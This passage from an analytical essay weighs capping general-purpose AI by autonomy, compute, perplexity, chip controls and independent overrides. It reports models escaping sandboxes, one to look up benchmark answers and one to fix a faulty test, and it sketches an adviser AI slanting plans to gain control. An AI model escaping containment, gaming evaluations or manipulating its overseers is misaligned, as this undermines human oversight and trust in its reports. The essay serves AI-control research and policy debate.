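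The Batch's editors objected to the visible version of the limit too, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing products. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the limit, since the restricted work is what its rivals do. The limit would be easier to accept as a safety cap if the company said what evidence would persuade it to help a careful competitor.

### Limits on what agents do alone

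Blocking requests works less well for an agent, which may take hundreds of actions after a single harmless instruction. Organisations therefore also limit what an agent can access and how much time or money it can use, and they require approval for certain steps.

According to TechInformed, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises that before connecting an agent to real data, an organisation should decide who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. The centre also recommends "least privilege", which means giving the agent only the access its task requires.

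Labs have to enforce these permissions outside the model. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment meant to contain it, and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

A cap on each purchase can still allow excessive total spending, just as insulin pumps that capped each dose but not the number of doses could still deliver too much insulin. Suppose a company lets an AI agent make purchases of up to $50 without approval. If a fault makes the agent place 40 orders an hour, it can spend $2,000 an hour without breaking the rule. A daily limit of $500 would stop it after ten $50 orders.

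Approval steps take time. If an agent asks for permission 120 times an hour and each request takes 20 seconds to read, someone spends 40 minutes of every hour reading them. That person will be tempted to stop reading, and may end up like the Patriot crews, who had the final say but little basis for overriding the computer.

Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed a scale for such choices in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). It grades an agent by the role left to its user:

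| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and carry out the work together |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or an action needs consent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone while the user watches and can stop it |

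"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. On the paper's five-level scale, a developer could cap a very capable agent at level 2, where the user and agent share the planning and the work. At level 4, the agent needs the user's consent for some actions, but the scale doesn't specify which ones. An agent that must ask before every payment and one that must ask only before payments above $10,000 would both qualify, so a useful limit also needs a list of the actions or amounts that require consent.

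Commercial pressure favours the higher levels. Anthropic advertised that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could work alone for longer than any earlier Claude model. The payments company Stripe reported that, in an early test, Fable made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. If engineers had approved every edit, most of the time saved would have been lost. Reviewing only the finished work takes less time, but it comes too late to prevent an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

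### The dropped promise to pause

A company can also limit what it builds. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, reasoning that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on.

That reasoning has some merit. If a company with a one-month lead stops for three months, it ends up two months behind, and a less careful company may then be in the lead. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise. A commitment to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and it offers little protection if the company can drop it because the race is close.

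Critics raised the decision again in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the dropped commitments. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

The change counts as erosion because Anthropic made it in response to what rivals were doing, not to new evidence that training without the promise was safe. Anthropic has not given up every limit under pressure, however. In the same month, it risked losing billions of dollars in revenue by refusing to drop its two prohibitions in the Pentagon dispute. But those prohibitions restricted one customer's use of a finished model, whereas a pause would have held back the company's whole business. Dario Amodei has since called for legal limits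 that would bind every leading lab.

### Models that stay inside the company

The last option is to build a stronger model and not release it. Anthropic did something close to this in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies. It widened access in June, after developing the classifiers for Fable. Anthropic made general release conditional on safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse, and it judged for itself whether it had met that condition.

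On 24 November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

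Anthropic replied, correctly, that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said that it might slow down or hold back. Withholding a model prevents misuse by customers, provided nobody steals the weights, but does much less about a model that is itself hard to control. Employees may still use it to write code and run experiments, and outside researchers have less chance to discover what is wrong with it. A model that works on the company's own software may also gain access to the systems meant to contain it.

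## Does the engineering case carry over to general-purpose AI?

Someone who wants AI labs to copy the engineers' practice of capping machines needs four premises:

1. Developers can name the dangerous ability and measure it in advance.
2. They can limit it without losing most of the benefit.
3. The limit survives pressure from the system's owner, its users and the system itself.
4. The same limit binds rivals, or a lab loses little by accepting it alone.

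Labs should cap their models if four conditions hold: the capability can be measured, a capped system is still useful, the system does not try to get around the cap, and competitors accept the same limit. A robot arm that works beside people comes close to meeting all four. Its speed is easy to measure, a slow arm can still pack boxes, the arm does not search for ways around its controller, and competing manufacturers work to the same standard. A language model differs from the arm on all four points, though some of the differences matter more than others.

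### Looking for a 250 mm/s

An industrial robot's speed affects the force of a collision, which gives the 250 mm/s speed limit a physical basis. A standards committee choosing a similar limit for a language model could not rely on that relationship.

The most literal way to apply the engineering approach to general-purpose AI would be to limit output speed. A slower agent gives people more time to notice a mistake and step in, which helps when the harm comes from many small actions. But slowing a model down doesn't prevent it from writing a working cyberattack.

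Computing power is a better candidate for a limit. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes two starting limits. The total computation behind any model output could not exceed 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic that AI chips perform), and a model could not run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. At that speed, 10^27 operations would take about 116 days. Companies would have to report their computation once it reached a hundredth of either limit. Aguirre thinks governments could check compliance because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

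These limits are high. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler raised the possibility that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP per second could exceed the basic functional capacity of a human brain, and Aguirre's speed limit is 100,000 times that speed. The limits are meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Aguirre concedes that unless a compute limit is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent systems that are less extreme but still very disruptive.

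Better algorithms also weaken a compute limit, because they get more ability out of the same computation:

effective computation = physical computation × algorithmic efficiency

If training became twice as efficient every year, a lab limited to 10^27 FLOP could, after three years, build a model that would originally have taken 8 × 10^27 FLOP. To hold ability steady, regulators would have to halve the cap every year, which would leave it at 1/64 of its original level after six years. If the price of computation also halved every two years, the cost of a training run at the cap would fall from $1 billion to about $2 million over those six years. Thousands of organisations could afford that, so watching a few large companies would no longer be enough. These rates are illustrative. Keep the Future Human acknowledges the problem and allows that computation may eventually become largely irrelevant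 as a measure.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), suggests measuring the result of training instead. It proposes that labs compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, so lower values mean better prediction.

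overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures. The last column of the table converts them into a typical probability (the geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
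| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

Unlike computing power, perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, who considers perplexity a much better measure than computing power for this reason. The commentator is unsure, however, that it is the right measure for setting the pace of AI.

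A committee could therefore write "no model below 0.70" into a standard, but nobody has a formula connecting 0.70 to any particular harm. According to overfeed.news, reasoning step by step can help a model solve harder problems without lowering its perplexity, so two models with the same score may differ a good deal in what they can do. Labs would also have to test on the same text and keep that text out of their training data. A model trained without dangerous biology could score almost the same as one trained with it, because that material is a small part of all writing.

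The remaining option is to test the dangerous ability directly, as Moonshot did with hacking. This is much closer to the harm, but the result depends on how many attempts the model gets and how good its tools are. A safe score this year may also not be safe next year, because the world's software defences change every month, unlike the stiffness of a human chest, which is the equivalent term in the formula for robots.

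In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre defines a safety guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that number. Perplexity and computation provide numbers but little reason to believe them. The premise that developers can measure danger in advance therefore holds only for dangers that someone can already describe as a task, such as breaking into a particular kind of network. It fails for the danger that a model escapes control in a way its testers never thought of. For dangers of that kind, computation and perplexity are better used to trigger closer testing than as limits.

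### How much of the benefit survives

Eye-screening software is useful to a clinic even though it can diagnose only one disease. Aguirre would likewise let AI developers keep any two of high autonomy, generality and intelligence if they held back on the third. Keep the Future Human would use liability law to push companies that way:

| System | What it lacks | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Limited personal assistant | High intelligence | Lower liability |
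| Self-driving car | Generality | Existing regulation, no extra liability |
| Very capable general system that only answers questions | Autonomy | Lower liability |
| Full AGI | Nothing | Strict liability, in some cases with criminal penalties for individuals |

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its system causes even if nobody can prove the company was careless. A developer could avoid this liability by making a convincing safety case.

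Aguirre thinks people would "lose surprisingly little", because scientists and doctors with powerful tools could achieve most of the promised benefits of AGI. He admits that cures would take longer to arrive and calls this a real drawback, but argues that waiting is still better because almost everyone would enjoy the benefits later, whereas rushing could end in disaster. This argument is weaker for people who are seriously ill now, because they are the ones who would die before the benefits arrived. Companies also have more to give up than they did when Aguirre wrote in March 2025, since capable general models that work as agents are now ordinary products.

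Drexler's model, comprehensive AI services, replaces a single general agent with many systems that each do a bounded job, including developing new services. A translation service might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. If this is right, a developer can limit what a system does without limiting what it knows. Drexler argued that a set of such services could do everything a general agent could, so companies would have little reason to build the riskier agent.

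In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system with almost no autonomy and no goals of its own to pursue in the world. One component would generate theories to explain observations, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would include estimates of uncertainty in their output. Researchers could use the system to speed up science. It could also check an AI agent's proposed actions and block those that looked too likely to cause harm.

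Bostrom doubted that a cap on intelligence could leave a system both useful and safe. In *Superintelligence*, he argued that an AI stunted too little might be clever enough to find a way to make itself cleverer, while one stunted too much would be just another piece of dumb software. OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest there is some room between these extremes. A model held at 0.80 would predict text much better than GPT-4, which many people already found useful, but would fall short of the model that started producing new mathematics. However, nobody knows whether 0.80 is safe, and new mathematics is one of the benefits people want.

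Bostrom's dilemma is a much weaker objection to the other kinds of cap. It rests on the assumption that a system's ability is a single quantity, but a lab can limit a model's permissions, or its knowledge of one subject, without limiting its intelligence.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a system restricted to giving information will be less intelligent than one that can act, because choosing actions is part of learning and thinking well. An agent can decide which data to collect next, how long to spend on a problem and when to look something up. A medical trial that adapts as results come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need, and the same advantage applies to machines. Gwern also offers a short proof that, given enough data, the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent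 can always choose to only answer questions.

The proof doesn't show how large the gap is, and for many jobs it may be small. Many of the essay's examples are actions inside the computation, such as a network selecting which part of an image to focus on. A cap on autonomy can permit these and forbid only actions that affect the outside world. Pachocki's account also suggests the gap may be small. He describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence gained by training a predictor on a very large dataset, and a predictor doesn't need to act on anything.

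So labs can probably limit a model's independence, or its knowledge of a few dangerous subjects, and keep most of its value. Limiting its general intelligence would probably sacrifice more of that value. Hacking is hard to separate from useful abilities, and other dangerous abilities that depend on reasoning are likely to be too.

### Pressure from owners, users and the system

The limits on an insulin pump hold partly because the pump enforces its own maximum rate regardless of the dosing software's commands. An AI lab can enforce some of its limits in a similar way, but it faces stronger pressure to remove them than a pump manufacturer does.

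Gwern's other argument is economic. Speeding up one part of a job makes the other parts take a larger share of the total time (Amdahl's law). If a job takes nine hours of work and one hour of human checking, dropping the check saves 10% of the time. If an AI does the work ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 hours and dropping the check saves 53%. At a hundred times faster, it saves 92%. The cost of keeping a human in the loop therefore rises as the AI improves, even if the person takes no longer than before.

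People may also get worse at checking. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which human players consult chess programs during the game. At first the players contributed a great deal, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Drexler expected the pressure to hand over control to be weaker for the decisions that matter most. Armies and traders may give machines tactical control because they have to act within seconds, but strategic decisions are slower, people can evaluate the advice they get, and the stakes give leaders a reason to keep control. This is plausible for a single large decision, such as whether to buy another company, but control can also pass to machines through thousands of small decisions that nobody would call strategic.

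Events have mostly supported Gwern's economic argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, points out that labs build agents because their users want them.

A factory robot arm does not look for ways around its speed limit, but a general-purpose AI that searches hard for ways to complete a task may find one that bypasses a limit. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. It argues that training a model to be more effective also tends to make it behave more like an agent.

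Even a system that only gives advice could work against the limits placed on it. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking an AI for the best plan to reach a goal with its controller's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be cleverer than anyone else available, so the best plan could be to put it in charge. A person could refuse, but Gwern, citing Stuart Armstrong, notes that the AI's summary of a plan might leave out a drawback that matters to people or present the plan in the most attractive light.

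Drexler's partial answer depends on how developers train the adviser. If they reward it whenever a client adopts its plan, it learns to persuade. Rewarding it instead for correctly predicting what would happen if the client adopted the plan removes that incentive. Drexler adds that competition may still favour advisers whose messages appeal to people for the wrong reasons.

A more general defence is to put the limit where neither the model nor its user can reach it. Keep the Future Human describes several controls that manufacturers could build into AI chips:

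- A chip could connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.
- It could perform a licensed amount of computation and then stop until someone renewed the licence.
- It could work differently, or not at all, outside a permitted location.

Modern phones already use similar hardware to prevent people from installing unapproved operating systems, and Aguirre says the relevant AI chips have what is needed for a first version of these controls. The controls would be much harder to defeat than a rule or a software setting. However, a chip that counts operations can't tell whether they are being used to design a vaccine or a virus.

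A limit on computation, money or network access can withstand considerable pressure if someone other than the model's owner controls the limit. If the owner controls it, whether it holds depends largely on the competition. Limits that depend on judging a model's outputs or intentions are much less likely to hold, because they have to be enforced by people in a hurry or by other AI systems.

### Whether rivals are bound

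A robot maker that follows the force limits loses little to rivals that ignore them. But if a careful AI lab stops development, a rival can take its customers and staff, and may build the dangerous system anyway.

A lab can adopt some capability limits by itself because it gives up little by doing so. Few customers want help with biological weapons, and most users lost little to the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Slowing down research is a much bigger sacrifice, which is why several lab leaders now want rules that apply to every lab.

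On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published an outline of possible legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that it is possible to build AI safely. He wants to slow down instead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five proposals:

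- Labs would assess the risks of each frontier model when they started to train it or use it internally, without waiting for its release.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do.
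- A waiting period would delay the use of each new frontier model in building its successors.
- An agency would stop models that passed set thresholds of ability without matching safety and security.

In September, Amodei had also considered limiting how much computation labs use to improve their models' abilities. According to Parekh, he now prefers thresholds because they reward a lab for making its models safer, whereas a compute limit only slows the lab down. That is a good reason, but thresholds depend on the advance measurements that are hardest to get.

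The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up the creation of the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that METR had found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Drexler expected automated research to produce this kind of acceleration, but he thought it need not be a problem as long as people managed the finished applications carefully. Amodei evidently disagrees, since his proposal would slow the research itself.

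He recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which may increase over time, and the newspaper attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver who slows from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

A rough calculation supports the complaint. During the wait, the lab can keep using its previous model for research, so it loses only the speedup from the new one. If the new model makes research 20% faster, the lab loses 2.8 days of work at the old pace during a 14-day wait, and would lose 18 days during a 90-day wait. The loss grows if each model brings a larger jump, which is when the wait would be most needed. Even so, two weeks is very little time to discover a subtle problem.

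Anthropic also put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says this helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused the training of its most capable models in September, Parekh notes. These measures are a real sacrifice for companies in a race, but each company imposed them on itself and can drop them whenever it likes.

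Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Parekh points out that OpenAI gives government no role and proposes no waiting period or enforcement. Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because requiring new evidence can be a strong limit. But the limit is weak if the lab that wants to continue also judges the evidence, as Boeing largely did with its flight-control software.

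### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules of their industry to suit themselves, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, as Karpf (2026) had observed in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Rules also often cost small companies a larger share of their budgets. A $20 million safety audit would take 0.2% of a $10 billion budget and 20% of a $100 million one.

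Some details of the plan fit the charge poorly. A company looking for protection would usually want a single national law that overrode stricter state rules and shielded it from lawsuits if it complied, but Parekh reports that Amodei asks for the opposite on both points. The power to block a training run would also apply to Anthropic, which would probably be among the first to reach the thresholds because it is a leading lab. The choice of tests is the part most open to capture, because a company could press for the ones it already passes. An agency with its own experts could guard against that by choosing the tests itself.

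Sacks's own alternative is to let labs slow down if they choose, but a lab that slows down alone does not bind its rivals. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that Sacks answered Amodei's September call for a slowdown with "go ahead, you guys are the frontier". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, likewise said that safety was the companies' responsibility.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Democratic control of both houses of Congress from January may help, but any bill would still need Trump's signature. An American law also would not bind Chinese labs. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. Aguirre wants the two governments to agree on compute limits and verify them through the chip supply chain. The two countries have no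 agreement on either safety coordination or compute limits.

As of December 2026, a lab's rivals are not required to match its limits, and the engineering argument supports some caps much better than others. Labs have a good case for limiting particular dangerous abilities and the independence of their agents, where a lab would lose little enough to act alone. A cap on general intelligence would need a better measure of danger, a law that covers competitors, and probably an international agreement.

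### What labs could borrow

Some of the engineers' habits would be useful to AI labs even without agreement on a cap for intelligence.

A lab could design for the worst malfunction, as OpenAPS did with faulty insulin commands, by assuming that an agent will repeat the most harmful action its permissions allow, all night, with nobody watching. If staff couldn't repair the damage in the morning, the permissions are too broad. For an agent that manages files, this would mean keeping backups that the agent cannot delete.

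Insulin systems limit the total amount of active insulin as well as the rate of delivery, and AI systems should also limit both. A daily limit on each agent is not enough, since a company can run many copies of it. If each of 500 copies may spend $500 a day, together they can spend $250,000. The limit on the total should therefore cover all the copies, and should include computation and messages sent as well as money.

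An AI developer could borrow the FDA's change control plans, which list changes that are approved in advance. The list could include further training or access to a new tool, and any change not on it would need a fresh review. Because retraining can have side effects, each retrained model would have to repeat all the safety tests.

A lab should have to produce new evidence before raising a limit. Following the model of the FDA's conditions for the Sedasys sedation machine, it would have to publish the tests and the pass mark before it knew the results, and let an outside body judge them. The tests should also be affordable enough to finish, which the Sedasys studies may not have been.

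Like OpenAPS's temporary insulin rates, an agent's passwords and access rights could expire unless a person or a separate system renewed them. Aguirre's licensed chips would apply the idea to a whole model. Developers would need to plan a safe stopping point, because an agent that loses access halfway through moving a database could leave it in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started.

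A general-purpose AI agent should have a simple, independent override, modelled on Simplex, the design that backs up a complex controller with a simple one. The override would be a separate program with its own passwords and hardware. It would monitor a few measurable things, such as spending, network traffic and the number of running copies, and cut the agent off when any of them passed a limit. The agent must have no way to change it. *Keep the Future Human* suggests proving mathematically that certain properties hold, for example that a person can shut the system down, and says this is already possible for quite short programs. That is a strong reason to keep the override short. The override would not recognise a persuasive lie or a subtly flawed drug design, so those would still need a slower check by subject experts.
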